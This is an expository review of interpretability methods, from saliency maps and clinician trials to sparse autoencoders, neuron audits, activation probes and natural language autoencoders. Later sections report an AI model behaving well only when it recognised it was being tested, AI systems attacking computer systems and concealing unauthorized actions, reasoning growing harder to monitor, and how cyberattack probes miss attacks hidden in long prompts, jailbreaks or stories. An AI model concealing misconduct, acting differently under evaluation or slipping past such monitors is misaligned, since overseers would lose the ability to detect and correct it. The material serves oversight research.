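| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
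|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. Participants had some doubts about the model but did not reject it, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The sound model also got a median of 3 when participants saw the influential training images (those that most affected a given prediction), so these images may just have made people more cautious.

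Only participants who had been told what might be wrong and were given concept scores rejected the faulty model. Participants given saliency maps did not reject it, even when they had been warned. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. The user therefore has to think of the shortcut before the method can test for it.

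### Written explanations

Text could name the property that a map leaves out, as "the disc is large" distinguishes size from ratio. But the text has to be faithful to the network's actual basis for its decision, and the usual source of such text gives little assurance of that. Kayser and colleagues used sentences from radiologists' reports to train their network to write explanations, giving it the image and the diagnosis it had already chosen. Radiologists rarely cite a hospital marker as evidence of pneumonia, so a network trained on their sentences would probably describe the lungs even if its diagnosis depended on the marker.

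In one experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with text and 20 with both. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

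The worst case was wrong advice with text that described the image mostly accurately. Participants were then about 10 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. They also liked the text best. On average, they thought the model with saliency maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although all four models were equally accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

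A larger trial seems more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| GPT-4's advice | Advice correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
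| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice less often with the reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with almost no explanation. The estimate is rough because the step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases. Much of the benefit probably came from better advice and from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. A regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers found no significant advantage when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

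Cited sources can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

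In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought no source supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, but those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Since the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, some of the physicians who saw support may already have doubted their answers and been readier to see it. Trusting a supported answer was also reasonable on average, even though a source can support an answer without being the reason the model gave it. The model was right on 92.9 per cent of questions with a supporting source and 65.8 per cent of those without.

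Better reasoning may do more to prevent wrongful distrust than wrongful trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic system with a non-agentic reasoning model. It reports that the rate of distrust in correct outputs was 4.6 per cent for the agentic system and 52.9 per cent for the reasoning model. The rates of over-reliance on incorrect outputs were much closer, at 23.9 and 27.4 per cent.

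These trials of written explanations measure whether people notice a wrong answer, which is easier than noticing a wrong basis. A radiologist can catch a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with their own. But if the model bases a correct diagnosis on a hospital marker in the image, and its explanation describes the lungs, the radiologist sees no sign of a problem.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

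Defenders of explanation tools can reply that the tools should be tested on developers, not doctors. Kayser's participants spent about 40 seconds on each X-ray and could not rerun the model. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, guess what the model is using, and check the guess on altered images. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow in the background. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps for enlarged hearts sometimes highlighted a pacemaker, which is common in such patients but does not cause the condition. A developer who sees this can compare the model's accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers.

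The trials with clinicians provide little evidence about this use. The most relevant evidence comes from Adebayo and colleagues, and it gives the reply qualified support. They recommend that developers who suspect a visible shortcut make maps of images that contain it, for the class associated with it. But on the tagged hand X-rays, maps from the sound network, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map of the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but a developer still has to add the tag to other images and see whether the predictions change, which requires no explanation.

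A map can help people decide what to test, but it may not help with the signals that are hardest to guess. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.72 and 0.60 for models that used only birth year, sex and the X-ray view. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs removed. SHAP maps of such images highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. The masking showed that the networks could use something outside the lungs, but the maps did not show what it was. The researchers add that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss noise that a scanner adds to every image.

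## Features and computations that overlap inside language models

Saliency maps and word lists describe a model's input, but the model may depend on a property that can't be described in terms of pixels or words. Researchers with access to the model can look for a better description in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes thousands of these numbers in each layer. Most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. A common explanation is superposition, in which each number reflects a mixture of several features.

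On this view, a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers, and it is strong when the activations contain a lot of that pattern. Two features overlap when their patterns are similar enough that when one is strong, the other appears to be weakly present.

### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained a toy network that shows how superposition arises. The network receives the strengths of $n$ features, compresses them to $m$ numbers, and has to reconstruct the original list:

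$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of strengths and $h$ is the compressed version. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. To read a feature back, the network computes how far $h$ extends along that direction, adds a constant from $b$, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU step).

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how often the features occur. If all five are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each is absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network stores all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Anthropic's interpretability researchers conclude in the Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition can arise naturally when the useful features are sparse, meaning that each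 is absent from most inputs.

The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while directions two corners apart overlap by −0.81. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negatives with zero leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the others, so the network identifies A correctly. But if A and C are both present at strength 1, with B between them, A and C each read 0.19 and B reads 0.62. After the same subtraction only B remains, so the network detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C.

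When each feature occurs in 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 8 per cent of inputs, so the occasional mistake does less harm than dropping three features. If each occurred in half of inputs, two or more would occur together in 81 per cent.

### How much overlapping features interfere

Real networks have far more room. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.03.

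These small overlaps add up. If $k$ features are active at strength 1, with directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$, the reading for an absent feature with direction $u$ should be zero but is actually

$$u\cdot(v_1+\dots+v_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u\cdot v_i$$

The total error is a sum of $k$ independent errors of about 0.03 each, so its typical size is $\sqrt{k/1{,}000}$. Suppose the network has 100,000 features in all, and a feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5.

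| Active features | Readout noise | Absent features counted as present | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 on average | almost none |
| 250 | 0.5 | about 16,000 | about 40 |

With ten active features, superposition is nearly harmless. With 250, only about 210 of the roughly 16,000 features counted as present are real.

Researchers could do better by looking for the small set of features that jointly accounts for the activations, instead of checking each direction separately. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, this requires roughly $2k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions when $k$ of $n$ features are active. That is about 180 dimensions for ten active features out of 100,000, but about 3,000 for 250, so in 1,000 dimensions even the joint method would probably fail. Training can improve on random directions by keeping the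 directions of features that often occur together well apart. Still, the noise affects the network's later layers as much as it affects researchers, which limits how many strong features a network can usefully overlap at once.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by learning the directions. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations $a$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

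$$\hat{a}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(a)\,w_i$$

$F$ is the size of the dictionary, $w_i$ is the direction of item $i$, and $f_i(a)$ is its strength, which is zero for most items. Training minimizes the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active items. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few items. Researchers then name each item by looking at the texts that activate it.

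In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders went unused. In the largest, about 65 per cent were never active over ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

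The missing variance can matter a lot to the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the increase in *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on a linear scale. Loss falls more slowly as models improve, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do properly, and that sparse autoencoders could be useful without reconstructing activations well.

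Better autoencoders have since reduced the error, but Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) still describes it as significant, with no signs of going away. It also reports that larger dictionaries capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The error therefore includes features that nobody has extracted yet, as well as noise from overlapping directions.

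*Attribution graphs*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, show this remainder. Each one traces how a model produced one output from one prompt. Its nodes are the active items from a set of dictionaries covering every layer, and its arrows show how much each node contributed directly to each later one. The dictionaries are *transcoders*, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rewriting its activations. Because the imitation is imperfect, researchers compute the difference between the real and imitated outputs at each layer and token, and add it to the graph as an *error node*. The contributions then add up exactly to what the model computed.

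An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, since nobody knows what produced it. If a model's answer gets a score of 10, with 6 points from named features and 4 from error nodes, the contributions add up to the full score, but the graph explains only 60 per cent of it. The unexplained share grows as someone traces the causes further back. If named features supply 80 per cent of the influence on every node, the explained share falls to 51 per cent after three steps and 11 per cent after ten. The original graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the model drew on at each point, so they don't explain that part of the computation.

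This is a problem for anyone who wants a full account of a decision, but less of one for someone looking for surprises. Google DeepMind credits transcoders with helping to reveal that a model was planning ahead. A researcher can test such a finding by changing the relevant features and checking whether the output changes as expected, even if much of the graph remains unexplained. But some networks partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, so these tests can understate what the component normally does.

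### Finding the features and counting them

Activations can be unreadable because the directions are unknown or because a decision depends on a great many of them. Superposition causes only the first problem, which has now been proved solvable under certain conditions.

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$$

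Each $v_i$ is a hidden direction, and each $\sigma_i$ is a curve showing how the output responds to the strength of that feature. There may be many more directions than dimensions. Liu gives an algorithm that recovers, up to sign, every direction whose response is not close to a straight line, and approximates $f$ within a chosen region. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of dimensions, the number of features and the other parameters, such as the required accuracy.

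The algorithm relies on Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. A function that varies along only one direction is made up of waves along that direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the origin. A sum of $n$ such functions gives $n$ lines, which remain distinct however many there are. The algorithm measures how much of the transform falls in a large region, subdivides only the regions that contain some of it, and repeats until it has located the lines.

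To recover the function's directions, someone must be able to run it on inputs of their choice and get nearly exact answers. Liu notes strong evidence that no efficient general method can work from ready-made examples alone. No two directions can be almost the same, and the responses must be nonlinear, because linear responses add up to one linear function that countless other sets of directions would also produce.

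There must also be a limit on how steep the responses get. This condition excludes squares, which get steeper without limit. The sum $x_1^2+x_2^2$ equals the sum of squares along any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane, so no query could reveal which pair a model used. But a real response might look like a square over the range of activations a network normally produces, and telling the candidate pairs apart could then require activations far outside that range.

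The theorem also assumes that the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. A language model computes features from other features over dozens of layers, so the theorem applies only to parts of the model that are close to such a sum, and only if researchers know which activations to treat as the input.

Even when all the conditions hold, extraction does not guarantee a short explanation. If $f$ adds up 10,000 different responses, the algorithm returns 10,000 directions and 10,000 curves. Even if each had a clear name, the full list would be faithful but too long for anyone to use. In other cases, the right directions can make an explanation much shorter. A smoothed version of the majority rule with 10,001 votes depends on a single direction, the total number of yes votes, so the algorithm would return one item.

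### The case that neurons are already legible

Some researchers now think that the directions were never as hard to find as they seemed. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, makes the fullest case for this. Its argument is about *neurons*, the individual units in the part of each layer called the MLP, each of which computes one number per token. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that he and others had misread the evidence.

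Cammarata starts with InceptionV1, the image network behind the best-known examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied it. He retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated things to save space.

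In 2019 Cammarata helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and researchers assumed that later neurons recombined the pieces. Cammarata says that nothing in the network recombines them, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Language models looked even harder to interpret in 2023, when a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. With better tools and newer models, he now estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, since positive and negative values can have different effects.) He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arose as a neuron gradually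 extended from one meaning to an adjacent one. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. They also depend on a person's or a tool's judgement of what makes sense, and an explanation can make sense without being faithful. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more objective tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

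AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and substituting the simulated values for a switched-off neuron undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

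The last result is impressive because a vague description is unlikely to beat ten billion tokens of real text. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a neuron responds to, say, Colorado, the passages that activate it are easy to tell from random text. Also, if a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge mislabels 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge flags will actually activate the neuron.

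Independent work supports parts of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of a fact can therefore be spread across many neurons, much as information about race is spread across an X-ray, and still be made of parts that people can interpret.

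A model with legible neurons can still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that it probably exists in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Her reasoning is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If she is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream were addressing a real problem, but one that researchers could partly avoid by studying neurons.

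### How many neurons remain

Goodfire's results mainly concern whether each part has a clear meaning, but the number of parts a decision uses also matters to an overseer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8 per cent of neurons left after pruning is 320 of the 4,096 in the chosen experts, in each layer and for each token. A model with 40 layers would therefore use 12,800 neurons for one token. Reading a description of each, at one per second, would take more than three and a half hours, and a 300-token answer would involve 3.84 million neuron activations. These counts leave out an additional expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune.

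The same post measured how many neurons per token 23 open models have to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 1.3 million neurons (62 layers of 21,504), so it still needed about 287,000 per token, roughly twenty times as many as the smallest. By this measure, larger models are becoming both sparser and harder to read.

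The shortest possible explanations would need fewer neurons than these counts suggest. Keeping the strongest activations is a crude way to choose neurons, and a better method might preserve the same predictions with fewer. A single decision, such as whether to refuse a request, could also depend on far fewer neurons than are needed to preserve all of a model's predictions. An overseer could also group neurons with related descriptions, but would then lose sight of how the neurons in a group differ. Nobody has shown that these reductions would bring the number down from thousands to the handful that a person can reason with.

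The allowed error, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, is equivalent to cutting the computing power for training to about a third, according to the Chinchilla formula, the published relation between loss and training that Bushnaq used. This assumes the model's loss was 2.0 to begin with. Each weak activation is negligible on its own, but together they seem to contribute a good deal.

An average over ordinary text may also hide the cases that matter most for oversight. If removing weak activations doubled the loss on one token in 1,000 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous post, raised this kind of concern on 14 November 2026, four days after Goodfire published the paper. The post praises Goodfire's detailed work but asks which texts Goodfire used, since people study a model's internals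 largely to anticipate how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, the system prompts that developers write, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

That standard seems right, but Goodfire's published tests do not establish whether neuron descriptions meet it. The tests show that a description often predicts how one neuron behaves. Predicting a decision requires combining thousands of these descriptions and accounting for their interactions, and errors in the individual descriptions could add up or cancel out.

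### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The researchers were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour they now most wanted to study, which was large models reasoning at length and using tools. They had come to think that networks have some legible structure, which captures the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Past successes had come from the legible part, and researchers had made little progress on the rest.

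The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

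The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single direction. The Google DeepMind team now wants researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks like this one and to try simple methods first. It does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time, and it still wants some people to pursue it.

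Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives priority to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change more to new needs than to past disappointments. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

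Reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to oversee it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to have methods that inspect activations directly, even if they reveal only part of what a model is doing. These methods include probes and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

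## Detecting and describing internal states without a full account

An overseer can find out whether a model is handling a request for help with a cyberattack without describing every neuron involved. A probe can check the model's activations for that one property, and a natural language autoencoder can turn the activations into a few paragraphs of text. Both methods work on today's largest models, but they leave out most of what the activations contain.

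### How a probe adds up faint evidence

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are the activations for one token at one layer. Researchers find the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ by running the model on examples labeled as having the property or not, then adjusting the weights and the constant until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

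Harmful requests could leave a diffuse signal in a model's activations, like the one for race in X-rays. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations, and harmful requests raise each one by a twentieth of its standard deviation, independently of the others. A single activation is almost useless as a detector, with an AUC of 0.514, and any ten together reach only 0.545. But a probe that adds up all 4,000 has an AUC of 0.987, and removing any 400 lowers this only to 0.983.

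In this example the 4,000 weights are all equal, so printing them would not reveal what the signal consists of. Calling the weighted sum "harmful intent" explains it no better than the label "flaggable" explained the flagged scans.

Combining so many activations also makes it easy to find meaningless patterns. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trains probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, using up to 4,096 activations for each. With so few examples and so many weights, a probe can separate almost any two groups perfectly, so its accuracy on those 48 prompts is weak evidence of what the model represents. The paper therefore trains comparison probes on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. Probes also need to be tested on new examples, preferably ones unlike the training data.

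### Readable and unreadable detectors

A probe would be easier to understand if it used a few named features from a sparse autoencoder instead of thousands of raw activations. It would also have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected such sparse probes to generalize better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team tested this by using probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

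The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Some harmless prompts quoted harmful ones, for instance by asking how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen. A dense probe, which uses all the activations, had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new prompts.

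Part of the problem was the information that the autoencoder discards. The researchers also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These scored only 0.002 below probes on the real activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, but the gap grew to 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The discarded information, which nobody had named, seems to have mattered more on the unfamiliar prompts.

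Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Probes on autoencoder features beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. They also tested the probes with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or altered test data, and the autoencoder features gave no overall advantage under any of these conditions. On 60 of the datasets, combining features from every token raised the autoencoder probes' win rate to 19.6 per cent, but the rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

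A feature's name can also make the feature sound more general than it is. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature had the automatically written description "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989.

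Readable features did help with checking the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. In their early data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a dense probe could have learned to treat questions as safe. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which also helped the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dense probe can reveal such mistakes too. When they ran a probe for telling AI-written text from human text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. The AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop.

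These results may not count against autoencoders in particular. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that sparse probes might not generalize much better even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into human concepts, because harmful intent might depend on many concepts at once. Smith and colleagues also raise this possibility. The practical result for an overseer is the same either way, since requiring a detector with a few readable parts usually made detection worse on these tasks.

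### Probes in production

Monitoring a language model with a second one can double the cost of running it. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products.

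The simplest probe in the study averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. The one the researchers selected for further study takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. They trained both probes only on short prompts and conversations, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to classify the prompts.

| | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
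|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

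The averaging probe fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the attack's score. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, and an attacker inserts a 1,000-token request scoring +5 per token into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. The average rises only from −1 to −0.993. Using the maximum score avoids this, but a long prompt then has many more chances to set off a false alarm. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of a single odd token.

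These error rates come from test sets, and attacks are rare in real traffic. If 100 out of a million short prompts were attacks, the windowed probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 78 flagged prompts would be an attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Passing 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either system alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

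Anthropic's system against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse has a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic when it ran without blocking anything, while an earlier version had a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent. Both figures are for whole systems, not the probe alone, and they do not show how many attacks got through, because nobody knows how many there were. The evidence on that comes from testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding any one method that extracted answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

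### What an overseer can do with an alarm

Each of these detectors looks for a property that someone has named and illustrated with examples. A probe for cyberattacks may not flag a request for help with fraud, and it cannot flag a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

A probe may also be no better than simpler signals that need no access to activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) looks at probes for hallucinations, which are confident false statements. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations about as well as a probe or better. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could flag a hallucination before the model had written anything. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a better result for probes on a narrower task, tracking which entity in a text has which obligation. A probe trained once and then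 left unchanged outperformed the models' confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed together, it did so on five of the six.

The two papers also differ on whether a probe can help fix an error. In *Detection Without Correction*, changing the activations along the probe's direction did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models tested. In *Legible Failures*, a repair based on the probe raised accuracy in all eight models. As with race in the X-ray networks, a probe may find a pattern that the model does not use, and an overseer has to change the activations to learn whether the model uses it.

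An alarm also gives the overseer no reason to offer the person it affects. The windowed probe flagged about one in 15 harmless security questions, and a student whose question it blocked could learn that the score was above the threshold but not what was wrong with the question. A human reviewer could read the question and explain why they upheld or lifted the block, but that wouldn't explain why the probe flagged it. In a related point about research, Marks argues that using a probe only as a classifier should not count as interpretability.

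### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder does not need a named property. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector $h$, the full set of activations for one token at one layer, and writes a text $z$ about it. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to make the average squared error small:

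$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

$\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for texts that lead to a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The copies produce nonsense at first, so the researchers first train them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary texts. The reconstructions then account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent after the full training. A separate replication on the open model Qwen, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70 per cent.

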